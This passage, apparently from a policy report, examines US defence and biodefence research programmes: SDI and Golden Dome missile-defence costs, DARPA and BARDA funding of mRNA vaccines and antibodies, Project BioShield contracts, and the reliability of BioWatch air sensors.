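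The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site each. The treaty also banned the development, testing and deployment of space-based defences. The United States finished its one site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months. A decade of measurements had shown how little a nationwide defence would protect, which made it easier for negotiators to give one up. Defender contributed to this evidence, but Bell Laboratories, the Army's contractor, was making similar measurements, and the politics of détente mattered more to the treaty.

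### A mission set by the president

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Department of Defense then gathered more than 50 scientists and engineers to assess feasibility and plan the research. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) opened in 1984, reported directly to the defence secretary and took over DARPA's remaining missile-defence work. Its official purpose was to inform a later decision on deployment, but Reagan had already made up his mind. In a February 1985 note included in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, wrote that SDI and deep cuts in nuclear weapons were both "articles of faith with the President", and that officials had no agreed way to reconcile them.

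SDIO spent about $30 billion by 1993. Much of the early money went on lasers and particle beams, which would hit missiles at or near the speed of light. In 1987 an American Physical Society study group with access to classified research found that every candidate weapon needed its power and beam quality to improve by a factor of 100 or more. The group estimated that it would take at least ten years of intensive work to judge whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. SDI officials called this too pessimistic, but the physicists turned out to be right. According to the society's 2025 study, a laser would need about 3 megawatts to disable an ICBM from hundreds of kilometres away, whereas the 60-kilowatt laser on some American destroyers can destroy only soft targets at short range, such as rubber dinghies. AIP, an American federation of physics societies, lists several later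 studies that reached similarly negative conclusions about lasers and interceptors in space.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) turned to small rockets in orbit that would ram missiles while the missiles' engines were still burning. The best-known design, Brilliant Pebbles, called for 4,600 interceptors, each with its own sensors and a protective "lifejacket". *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) cites a 1991 government estimate that works out at $1.4 million per interceptor. The Clinton administration cancelled the programme in 1993 and renamed SDIO.

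By then SDIO had fielded nothing that could stop an ICBM. Its research did contribute to PAC-3 and THAAD, interceptors now in service against shorter-range missiles. Some of the Brilliant Pebbles technology also flew on Clementine, a probe that mapped the Moon in 1994.

### Nitze's criteria and the price of one more missile

In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms-control adviser, proposed criteria for deciding whether missile defences were worth building. Arms Control Wonk (2010) summarises them as requiring a defence to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that it has to work, withstand an attack on itself, and cost less to extend than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. Nitze's reasons, quoted in Time, were that vulnerable defences would be "tempting targets for a first strike" and that each side would buy more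 missiles if they were cheaper than defences.

Interceptors in orbit fare badly on cost because they keep moving. At any moment most of them are too far from the launch site to help. Each can cover a circle whose radius is roughly its speed multiplied by the time available, which is the missile's burn time minus the time needed to detect the launch and fire. If the available time halves, the circle shrinks to a quarter of its area and the defender needs four times as many interceptors. The American Physical Society's estimates for two North Korean missiles show the effect:

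| Missile | Launched together | Interceptors with no time to decide | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15, liquid fuel, burns for 289 seconds | 1 | 400 | 500 |
| Hwasong-15 | 10 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18, solid fuel, burns for about 170 seconds | 1 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Hwasong-18 | 10 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These numbers assume perfectly reliable interceptors, and leave Alaska and some northern American cities undefended. The society's cost figures can then be used to price the defence against one additional Hwasong-15:

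1. With 30 seconds to decide, stopping ten missiles takes 5,500 interceptors, or 550 per missile.
2. Each interceptor and its supporting satellite weigh about 0.6 tonnes, so 550 of them weigh 330 tonnes.
3. Hardware and launch together cost $32–54 million a tonne, which makes $10.6–17.8 billion.
4. The extra missile costs the attacker about $20 million.

The defender therefore pays between 530 and 890 times as much as the attacker, which the society rounds to 1,000. The society took its prices from a 2012 study, and launches have become much cheaper since. Stein and colleagues assume a launch price of about $4,200 a kilogram and only $1.3 million per interceptor, a figure they consider unrealistically low. At those prices, 550 interceptors would still cost about $2.1 billion, or 105 times as much as the missile. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so the defender would also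 have to replace a fifth of them each year.

Missile defence can still be feasible against a poor country even if intercepting a missile costs more than building one. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, and a city is worth far more than the missile aimed at it. The United States would have no such economic advantage against China.

Supporters of SDI disputed critics' cost comparisons. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued in the 1980s that Soviet countermeasures would be more expensive and less effective than critics claimed, and rejected a Soviet estimate that they would cost 1–2% as much as the defence. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller calculated that Brilliant Pebbles would be cost-effective at the margin. But they allowed 600 seconds to intercept the Soviet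 SS-18, up to the release of its last warhead. Using data from a civilian rocket built from the same stages, Stein and colleagues put the actual burn time at 245–264 seconds. If the defender needs 30 seconds to fire, an interceptor has as little as 215 seconds to reach the missile before burnout, instead of the 570 seconds available under Canavan and Teller's assumption, and about seven times as many interceptors are needed.

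The Brilliant Pebbles interceptors were also vulnerable to attack. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory where the idea originated, estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Pebbles for about one-fortieth of what the Pebbles cost.

### Bargaining power or an arms race

The best case for SDI is that it gave the United States something to bargain with. The Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior* says Nitze hoped to connect Reagan's vision to a gradual shift from offensive to defensive weapons, and credits this effort with helping to bring about the arms-control advances of 1985 to 1988. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* argued for defences in their own right, on the grounds that even partial ones could protect the missiles needed for retaliation and limit the damage from an accidental launch.

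SDI also hindered arms control agreements. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear forces if SDI research stayed in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit failed. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that a deal on intermediate-range missiles include limits on SDI, and the two men signed a treaty eliminating those missiles that December. The threat of SDI probably helped to keep Moscow negotiating, but the breakthrough came after Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders that they could defeat SDI cheaply. Either way, its bargaining value came from Soviet fears about what the research might produce, since nothing SDIO had built reduced the damage a Soviet attack would do.

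The American Physical Society objects more generally that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, because a single warhead can kill a million people, but rivals respond to it from the start. American history supports the point about rivals, since the Air Force began its major effort on decoys in 1962, when worries about Soviet defences were growing.

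The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Defending America*, which favours stronger defences, says the country withdrew to allow a limited defence against states such as North Korea, and that later administrations largely kept to that policy. The resulting system has interceptors in Alaska and California that aim to hit warheads in space, where decoys work best. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the system, rejected the pessimistic conclusions of the American Physical Society's study when its first version appeared. Israel's success with Iron Dome does little to settle the dispute, because Iron Dome's targets are slower, shorter-range rockets with conventional warheads.

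### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a system, including interceptors in space, to defend the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The programme, soon renamed Golden Dome, goes well beyond research. Trump expected the system to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

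Trump put the price of Golden Dome at $175 billion in May 2025. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised this to $185 billion, which SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) says is widely regarded as far too low. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prices policies for Congress, estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). Wilkins's *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome* (2026) reports an estimate as high as $3.6 trillion from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

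These figures differ so much partly because they cover different systems. The Pentagon has not published a full design, so CBO created its own to fit the president's order. It includes 7,800 interceptor satellites. Forecast International's *Orbits, Budgets, and Absenteeism* (2026) reports that these would cost $723 billion to acquire, about 70% of the total acquisition cost. The satellites could engage ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time, whereas Wilkins puts the combined Russian and Chinese force at about 750.

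Ground-based interceptors are much cheaper. ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome* reports CBO's figure of about $15 billion for a field of 60, or $250 million each. If the defender fires two at each incoming missile, the cost ratio against a $20 million ICBM is 25 to 1. That ratio is still unfavourable to the defender, though far better than the ratio for interceptors in orbit. However, ground-based interceptors face the decoy problem that ARPA began measuring in the 1960s.

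Stein and colleagues studied the space layer in September 2026 and reached conclusions similar to the American Physical Society's. They estimated that defending against four North Korean missiles with a hypothetical 100-second burn would take more than 5,000 interceptors, assuming a speed of 4 kilometres a second and a 30-second delay before firing. Defending against missiles from China's silos would take several thousand interceptors under the most optimistic assumptions and tens of thousands under less optimistic ones. Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites.

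Congress has also become wary of how the administration is funding the programme. In November 2026 Senate appropriators cut the administration's $17 billion request in a draft bill and warned that relying on a separate budget process "threatens" Golden Dome's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary lists $9.4 billion in ordinary annual funding for items the administration had hoped to fund through that process. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reported that Guetlein had warned the effort would probably end without the additional money.

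### Russian and Chinese responses

China has said that interceptors in orbit would turn "space into a war zone", and Russia has called them "very destabilizing", according to *Star Wars redux*, published by Space4Peace, a group that campaigns against weapons in space. Both countries have practical ways to respond. Soviet scientists described most of them in the 1980s, when they recommended an "asymmetric response" to SDI that involved attacking the defence directly and changing Soviet missiles so that it could not intercept them.

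Russia and China have tested missiles that can destroy satellites. Russia has also deployed Peresvet, a mobile laser that dazzles satellites, with at least five of its mobile missile divisions. American officials say Russia is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which could disable many interceptors and civilian satellites at once.

Missiles can also burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that cutting a solid-fuel missile's burn to 100 seconds would add only 5% to its weight. Russia designed the Topol-M to burn faster than its predecessor. In 2017 it also tested giving each warhead its own small propulsion stage, so that one interception after separation would no longer stop them all. Its new Sarmat missile, which had its second successful test in May 2026, may be able to approach the United States over the South Pole and avoid much of the existing warning and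 defence network.

Golden Dome did not cause most of these changes to Russian and Chinese nuclear forces, since Russia's Topol-M missile dates from the 1990s and analysts discovered China's new silo fields in 2021, four years before Trump's order. Fear of future American defences may have contributed to both, but so may the wish to survive a first strike. Neither government has published the planning documents that would show how much each motive mattered.

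## Vaccines and antibodies at speed: DARPA and BARDA

Vaccines have usually taken years to develop, but a new virus can spread around the world in weeks. DARPA began funding faster methods in 2011, and in December 2020 the United States authorised a COVID-19 vaccine from Moderna, one of the companies DARPA had backed. By then most of the public money was coming through BARDA.

### Why DARPA backed genetic vaccines

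DARPA wanted to protect soldiers who may deploy at short notice to places with diseases for which no vaccine exists. Even an existing vaccine can take several doses, and weeks or months, to protect them. The agency wanted something that would work almost at once, even against an unknown germ, so its ADEPT programme (Autonomous Diagnostics to Enable Prevention and Therapeutics) backed vaccines and antibodies in the form of genetic instructions, either DNA or RNA. A traditional vaccine contains a virus or a piece of one, and each needs its own manufacturing process. With a genetic vaccine, a company could in principle switch to a new disease by changing the instructions and keeping the rest of the process the same.

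Drug companies had little reason to develop RNA drugs for rare infections. The main customers for a drug against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne fever, would be poor countries and armies, and an outbreak may end before the drug is ready. Companies did see promise in RNA for other diseases. In March 2013 AstraZeneca paid Moderna $240 million upfront for work on heart disease and cancer drugs, according to Fierce Biotech's *Moderna lands $25M grant to develop its RNA platform against infectious diseases*. That was almost ten times what DARPA would later offer.

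DARPA gave Moderna a $0.7 million seedling grant the same month and an award of up to $24.6 million over five years that October. Xconomy's *Moderna Snags $25M DARPA Grant to Fight Pandemics With mRNA Drugs* described the technology as "one of the wilder ideas in biotechnology". Moderna (2013) announced the award as funding for drugs that would make the body produce antibodies, though people often remember it as money for a vaccine. DARPA had chosen another group first, awarding $33.1 million in 2011 to one that included CureVac, a German company whose first COVID-19 vaccine later proved only about 48% effective.

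Moderna's antibody protected animals against chikungunya, and DARPA then paid for studies in monkeys and for production to the standard drug regulators require. Moderna paid for the first human trial, in 22 healthy volunteers. In 2019 the company reported that the treatment appeared safe and that the volunteers' bodies had made the antibody at protective levels.

DARPA's *ADEPT* wrongly describes this trial as the first human test of an RNA vaccine. The volunteers received instructions for an antibody, and people had received RNA vaccines years earlier. *How Did We Get Here*, a review of vaccine history, names the scientist Steve Pascolo as the first person to receive one. DARPA also writes that Moderna began testing gene-encoded antibodies against COVID-19 in March 2020, but that trial tested Moderna's vaccine.

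ADEPT's link to patient treatment is clearer for Ebola. After the 2014 epidemic in West Africa, Congress gave the programme extra money, some of which went to mAb114, an antibody discovered by scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). DARPA also helped to pay for extra doses in 2018. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, about 35% of patients who received mAb114 died, compared with 50% of those who received an older antibody treatment. The antibody is now a licensed drug, Ebanga, and the US government plans to add it to the national stockpile.

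### How an mRNA vaccine and a transferred antibody work

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, is the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. An mRNA vaccine uses it in four steps:

1. Scientists read the virus's genetic sequence and choose a protein that the immune system can recognise. For COVID-19 this was the spike, which the virus uses to enter cells.
2. They make mRNA that encodes the protein and wrap it in tiny droplets of fat, which protect it and help it into cells.
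3. After the injection, cells take up the mRNA and make the protein for a short time. The mRNA then breaks down.
4. The immune system reacts to the protein by making antibodies and memory cells. This takes weeks, but the memory can last much longer.

Giving a patient antibodies provides protection without waiting for the immune system to make its own. Scientists take blood from somebody who has recovered, find the immune cells that make the most potent antibodies, and copy the relevant genes into cells grown in large tanks. Those cells produce the antibody, which patients receive by infusion or injection. Protection starts within hours but fades over weeks or months, because the patient's immune system has not learned to make the antibody.

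DARPA's plan combined the two methods. Doctors would inject the mRNA for an antibody and the patient's cells would make it, avoiding the slow and expensive process of growing antibodies in tanks. Doctors could give a vaccine at the same time, and the antibody would protect the patient until the vaccine took effect.

In 2017 DARPA made this the basis of the Pandemic Prevention Platform, or P3, which aimed to identify, test and mass-produce a countermeasure within 60 days of an outbreak's detection. P3's teams rehearsed on influenza, Zika and the coronavirus MERS. DARPA's *Adept/P3* reports that they showed how to find and test antibodies in "just a few months", rather than years. This was still longer than 60 days, and it did not include producing antibodies for a whole population.

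### Project BioShield and the VaxGen contract

A countermeasure also needs a buyer. In late 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The government wanted new treatments, but drug companies said they could not justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on products that people might never need.

Congress responded in 2004 with the Project BioShield Act and $5.6 billion to spend over ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains that the government promises to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if a company succeeds in developing it. The government could originally make this promise up to eight years before delivery, and can now make it up to ten years before. The contracts cover only threats that the Department of Homeland Security considers serious enough to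 affect national security, such as anthrax, smallpox or nerve gas. The Act also let the health department authorise unapproved medicines in an emergency. That power, under which Americans received their first COVID-19 vaccines, may have saved more lives than anything BioShield bought.

The first contract went badly. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The existing vaccine required six doses over 18 months, and the new one was supposed to need no more than three. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), an investigation by Congress's auditors, found three causes of failure:

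- Officials signed the contract before VaxGen had solved basic manufacturing problems, and demanded the first 25 million doses within two years. They put the chance of success at 80–90%, but that was a guess and they had no objective test of how mature the product was.
- VaxGen accepted terms that its managers knew it would probably not meet. It lacked expertise in keeping a vaccine stable and had few ways to raise more money.
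- Nobody knew at the start what evidence the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would require before allowing emergency use.

VaxGen's anthrax vaccine broke down too quickly in storage, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. It had paid the company only about $2 million, for security improvements, so the main loss was time. Miller's *US cancels anthrax vaccine contract* put the delay to the planned stockpile at three years or more. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* noted that large drug companies had mostly stayed away from BioShield. This left the government dependent on firms that could not absorb a setback.

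### Why a promise to buy was not enough

Suppose a vaccine costs $300 million to develop and has a 30% chance of success. Ignoring profit and production costs, a company needs a $1 billion purchase on success to break even on average (0.3 × $1 billion = $300 million). A small company may not be able to raise $300 million even if the government promises that purchase. If the government pays $200 million of the development cost, the company has to raise only $100 million, and a purchase of about $333 million is enough. The government's expected cost is $300 million either way ($200 million plus 0.3 × $333 million in the second case), but when it funds development, it loses money if a product fails and has to judge which products deserve support.

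Congress created BARDA to make those payments in the same month that VaxGen lost its contract. Over the next few years it moved about $1.8 billion from BioShield's purchasing fund to BARDA's development work. The law that created BARDA also allowed BioShield contracts to pay a company up to half their value as it reached development milestones. The Congressional Research Service's figures show what the rest of the fund had bought by 2014:

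| Threat | Committed | Main purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | $1,456m | 28.75 million doses of the existing vaccine, two antibody treatments |
| Smallpox | $1,085m | 24 million doses of a safer vaccine, 1.7 million doses of an antiviral |
| Botulism | $476m | 200,000 doses of antitoxin |
| Radiation | $235m | Drugs that restore blood cells or protect against radioactive material |
| Nerve agents | $58m | A drug against seizures |

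No one can say how much safer these purchases made the country, since nobody has attacked it with any of these agents on a large scale. The smallpox vaccine also works against mpox, a related virus, and the United States used its supply in the 2022 mpox outbreak.

### COVID-19

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. NIH and Moderna settled the vaccine's design three days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 63 days after the design was settled. The main trial, with about 30,000 people, began on 27 July and found the vaccine 94% effective against symptomatic illness. The FDA authorised it on 18 December, 340 days after the design was settled. Trials took most of that time, and better genetic technology could not have shortened them much.

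What money could do was remove the wait after the trials. In May 2020 the health department and the Pentagon launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anybody knew whether they worked. It backed two candidates in each of three technologies. The table shows the first main awards to each company, as the government and the companies announced them in 2020:

| Company | Type of vaccine | Early commitment | First US authorisation |
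|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.5bn | December 2020 |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95bn | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Harmless carrier virus | $1.5bn | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless carrier virus | $1.2bn | None |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6bn | July 2022 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | About $2bn | None |

*Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* puts BARDA's total funding for vaccine development at more than $10 billion. Up to $955 million of Moderna's share was for development, and the rest was for doses. The August contract for those doses (U.S. Army Contracting Command, 2020) covered 100 million, with options for up to 500 million. Pfizer took no American development money and would be paid only on delivery, much as in the VaxGen contract. The arrangement worked this time because Pfizer could afford the loss if its vaccine failed.

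Operation Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had released about 64 million by the end of that month. Still, two highly effective vaccines were in use within a year of the publication of the virus's genome, which few experts had expected.

### The first antibody and the variants

P3 was tested in a real outbreak in February 2020, when AbCellera, a Canadian company in the programme, received blood from one of the first Americans to recover from COVID-19. Working with NIH scientists, AbCellera searched more than five million immune cells and found the antibody bamlanivimab. Its partner, the drug company Eli Lilly, had given the antibody to patients by 1 June, 97 days after the sample arrived. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, a review of pandemic research, identifies bamlanivimab as the first antibody of its kind against COVID-19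 to reach human testing. The FDA authorised it on 9 November, 258 days after the sample arrived.

AbCellera's search was as fast as DARPA had hoped, but trials and manufacturing were slow. Lilly still grew the antibody in tanks because the injection of antibody genes that was supposed to remove that step was not ready. Bamlanivimab also had to be given by infusion early in the illness, at a time when hospitals were short of staff.

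An antibody sticks to one small part of the spike, so a mutation there can make it useless. Variants that resisted bamlanivimab spread quickly, and in April 2021 the FDA withdrew permission to use it alone, five months after granting it. Lilly combined it with a second antibody, and in a trial the combination cut hospital admissions and deaths among high-risk patients from 7.0% to 2.1%, but it did not work against the Omicron variant. AstraZeneca's Evusheld, developed from antibodies that another P3 team at Vanderbilt University had found, lost its authorisation in January 2023 for the same reason. BARDA supported five such antibody products in all, according to *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*, and none kept working against later variants.

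### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Deaths prevented by vaccines can't be counted directly, so researchers estimate them with models. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination*, simulated the epidemic in 185 countries and territories. They fitted the model to each country's recorded COVID-19 deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. The run without vaccines produced 14.4 million more deaths over the first year of vaccination. When they instead fitted the model to excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal level, the difference was 19.8 million.

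The second run is the weak point because it assumes that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Many would have stayed at home for longer, and governments might have kept restrictions in place, which would have prevented some of the deaths but caused other harms.

In *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination*, John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated that vaccines averted far fewer deaths, 2.5 million between 2020 and 2024 (range 1.4 to 4.0 million). For each age group, they multiplied the estimated number of infections by the chance of dying and by the vaccines' effectiveness, rather than simulating the spread of the virus. They also assumed lower death rates. The true number is uncertain, and estimates differ several-fold, but even the lowest is more than a million lives.

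### DARPA's share of the credit

These estimates cover every COVID-19 vaccine, and most had nothing to do with DARPA. The best evidence against giving the agency much credit is the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. BioNTech, a German company, used the same basic technology as Moderna without DARPA's money, and its vaccine was authorised in the United States a week before Moderna's. The German government supported BioNTech with up to €375 million in 2020.

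Both vaccines also depended on older work. French scientists made an early mRNA vaccine in 1993. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found how to alter mRNA so that it provoked less inflammation, work that later won them a Nobel Prize. NIH and university scientists worked out how to hold a coronavirus spike protein in the right shape. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to produce a vaccine quickly, and concluded that years of research and trials on other diseases had made the two companies faster.

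That last finding supports giving modest credit to DARPA, which paid for some of Moderna's early work on infectious diseases. The sums were small. Hussain Lalani and colleagues (2023), in *US Public Investment in Development of mRNA Covid-19 Vaccines*, traced $337 million of American public funding from before the pandemic. BARDA supplied $148 million, NIH $116 million and the Defense Department $72 million. The government then spent $29.2 billion to buy doses. Morten (2023), in *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine*, argues that the public received too little affordable access and control in return for its support.

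DARPA could deserve only a small share of the credit and still have made an excellent investment. If Moderna's vaccine accounted for 5% of the low estimate of 2.5 million deaths averted, and DARPA's early support was responsible for 10% of Moderna's contribution, then an award of about $25 million saved 12,500 lives, at about $2,000 each. Both percentages are invented. Even if the true cost, including ADEPT's other projects, was ten times higher, it would be only $20,000 a life. However, the benefit would be close to zero if BioNTech and others would have filled the gap without delay.

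The case for DARPA is stronger for antibodies than for vaccines. AbCellera was ready in January 2020 largely because DARPA's P3 programme had paid it to prepare, and the FDA authorised AbCellera's antibody about a month before any vaccine. But antibodies protected far fewer people than vaccines did, and only until the virus changed.

### The 2025 cancellations

On 5 August 2025 HHS, the US health department, announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from others, and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. A few projects near completion could continue, but BARDA would start no new ones. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) noted that President Trump had once called the vaccines a "modern-day miracle". In late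 May the department had already cancelled $766 million in awards to Moderna for pandemic influenza vaccines.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to fund vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutated, including traditional whole-virus ones. According to AJMC (2025), Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called the decision "just wrong" and warned that it could leave the country vulnerable in a pandemic. Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reported that scientists rejected the official reasons as incorrect.

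Kennedy had a point about infection, because protection against catching COVID-19 fades within months and new variants weakened it further. But protection against severe illness, which is what prevents deaths, lasts longer. Mutation is a problem for whole-virus vaccines too, which is why manufacturers update flu vaccines every year. An FDA advisory panel has since unanimously supported Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. The decision to cancel also failed to account for the main reason for having mRNA vaccines in a pandemic, which is that manufacturers can redesign them in days. The cancellations will have done little harm if another technology proves as fast, but none has yet.

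### What the two agencies fund in 2026

BARDA now puts more emphasis on drugs that work against several viruses. In August 2026 it raised the value of a prize competition for broad antivirals to $150 million and named nine first-stage winners, who will receive $2.5 million each (ASPR, *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners*, 2026). The winners are targeting two virus families that include dengue, Zika and chikungunya. A drug that works against a whole family could be ready before anyone knows which member will cause the next outbreak. BARDA is also backing new antibiotics, portable tests and faster production of flu vaccines. The government's goal is to deliver pandemic flu vaccine within 12 weeks.

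DARPA's biology office has moved towards battlefield medicine. The newly approved programmes Koeris presented in 2024 dealt with sleep loss, chemical production, the evacuation of wounded soldiers and computer simulation of cells. Only the last had a direct link to biological threats. In *De-Risking Defense Health R&D*, Mogford (2026) still described the office's mission as denying enemies the use of biological weapons, but his main example was a competition to improve triage. He was speaking to military doctors, so he may have understated the office's other work.

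BARDA has a good record of getting products approved, but keeping them available is harder. By March 2026 the FDA had approved, licensed or cleared 110 products with BARDA's support, up from 86 in January 2024, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). Up to 13 products are due to move from BioShield to the national stockpile by 2029, but the stockpile's budget has not kept up with the cost. ASPR warns that products without a commercial market may disappear, wasting the money the government spent on developing them. Part of the funding gap that BARDA was created to close now comes after approval.

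BARDA's current funding also leaves a gap for natural outbreaks. It does not cover late-stage development or purchases for emerging diseases unless they fall under pandemic influenza, an official security threat or BARDA's work on general-purpose technologies. Ebola is officially listed as a security threat, but the only licensed vaccine and treatments work against one species, Zaire. When ASPR published its plan in July 2026, an outbreak of another species, Bundibugyo, was under way in Africa, and BARDA planned to start developing countermeasures during the response.

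## Sensors for attacks on cities: BioWatch and SIGMA

Drugs can protect people after a biological attack only if somebody notices it in time. A terrorist could release anthrax spores over a city without anyone seeing them, and the first patients would seem to have flu. In 2003 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched BioWatch, which collects particles from city air and tests them for dangerous germs. About a decade later DARPA began SIGMA, a network of small detectors meant to find radioactive material before anyone could use it in a weapon.

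### From release to alarm

Two nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, developed the technology behind BioWatch. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, describes it as "thrown together to meet a perceived national threat" after the anthrax letters of 2001. The system still depends on people carrying filters to laboratories:

1. A collector draws air through a filter for 24 hours.
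2. An operator replaces the filter and takes the used one to a local laboratory.
3. Laboratory staff run a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. They look for a short list of germs.
4. If the DNA matches, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", and local and federal officials discuss whether it means an attack.
5. If they decide that it does, health departments hand out antibiotics.

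The first three steps take 12 to 36 hours, according to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015). The time varies mainly because spores can land on a filter anywhere from a day to moments before an operator collects it. Transport and laboratory work then follow.

These hours matter because antibiotics work well against inhaled anthrax before symptoms begin and much less well afterwards. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, a funding notice for cities, cites an analysis that many victims could be critically ill within two days. An alarm at 36 hours would leave only 12 hours to reach them. American cities plan to get antibiotics to everyone who needs them within 48 hours of deciding to distribute them, so the last person would receive pills 60 to 84 hours after the release, even if officials decided as soon as the alarm sounded. Late pills would still save some people, because anthrax can take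 a week or more to develop.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former officials, argued in 2021 that patients arriving at hospitals would probably reveal an attack before BioWatch did, according to HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges*. The commission's report, *Saving Sisyphus* (2021), describes a hypothetical anthrax release in Philadelphia in which a filter tests positive but nobody can tell when in the previous 24 hours the attack took place.

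### Why most alarms are false

BioWatch produced 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014, according to GAO figures in Texas Public Radio's *US Bioterrorism Detection Program Unreliable, Report Finds*. That is about one a month, and none was an attack. DHS has objected to the term "false positive" because the laboratories often did find real DNA. Some of the germs BioWatch looks for, such as the bacterium that causes tularemia, live in the wild, and so do harmless relatives with similar DNA. This distinction does little to help a mayor decide whether to give a city antibiotics.

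Even a very accurate detector would have this problem, because attacks are so rare. Suppose laboratories test 600 filters a day, or 219,000 a year, and the test wrongly reports a match on only one clean filter in 20,000. Suppose also that terrorists attack one of the covered cities once every 50 years on average, and that the system detects 90% of attacks. These figures are invented, but they give a false-alarm rate close to the real one:

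| | Calculation | Alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 219,000 ÷ 20,000 | 10.95 |
| True alarms | 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.018 |

Only about one alarm in 610 would be real. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would improve this only to about one in 550. For half of all alarms to be real, the test could wrongly flag no more than one clean filter in 12 million.

A second test helps more. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of the false matches and never missed a real one, there would be about 0.11 false alarms a year, and one alarm in seven would be real. But the two tests' errors would have to be independent. If a harmless soil bacterium causes a false match on the first DNA test, it may well cause one on another test of the same filter. Matches on several neighbouring filters would be better evidence, since a large cloud of spores should reach more than one. Gathering more evidence, however,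 uses up some of the time BioWatch is meant to save.

### A system nobody had properly tested

A 2011 National Academies study cast doubt on whether BioWatch could detect attacks and whether officials could rely on its positive results. It found that the government had deployed the system too quickly to test and evaluate it properly. It also raised the question of how much early detection would achieve if the response was slow, and what other disease surveillance the same money could buy.

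Four years later GAO found that DHS still lacked reliable information about what BioWatch could do. Officials said it could detect a catastrophic attack, which they defined as one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never worked out how sensitive the equipment had to be to do that. DHS had commissioned four main tests of the equipment and several computer models of attacks, but no analysis had combined the two. Testers could not release live anthrax in a city, so they used sealed chambers and harmless substitutes, which left considerable uncertainty. GAO advised DHS not to upgrade BioWatch until it had established how well the existing system worked, and DHS generally agreed.

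The system could still work despite the poor test evidence, because a very large outdoor release might well leave spores on many filters. But the government had run BioWatch for more than a decade and still could not say how large a release had to be for the system to detect it.

### Two attempts at a replacement

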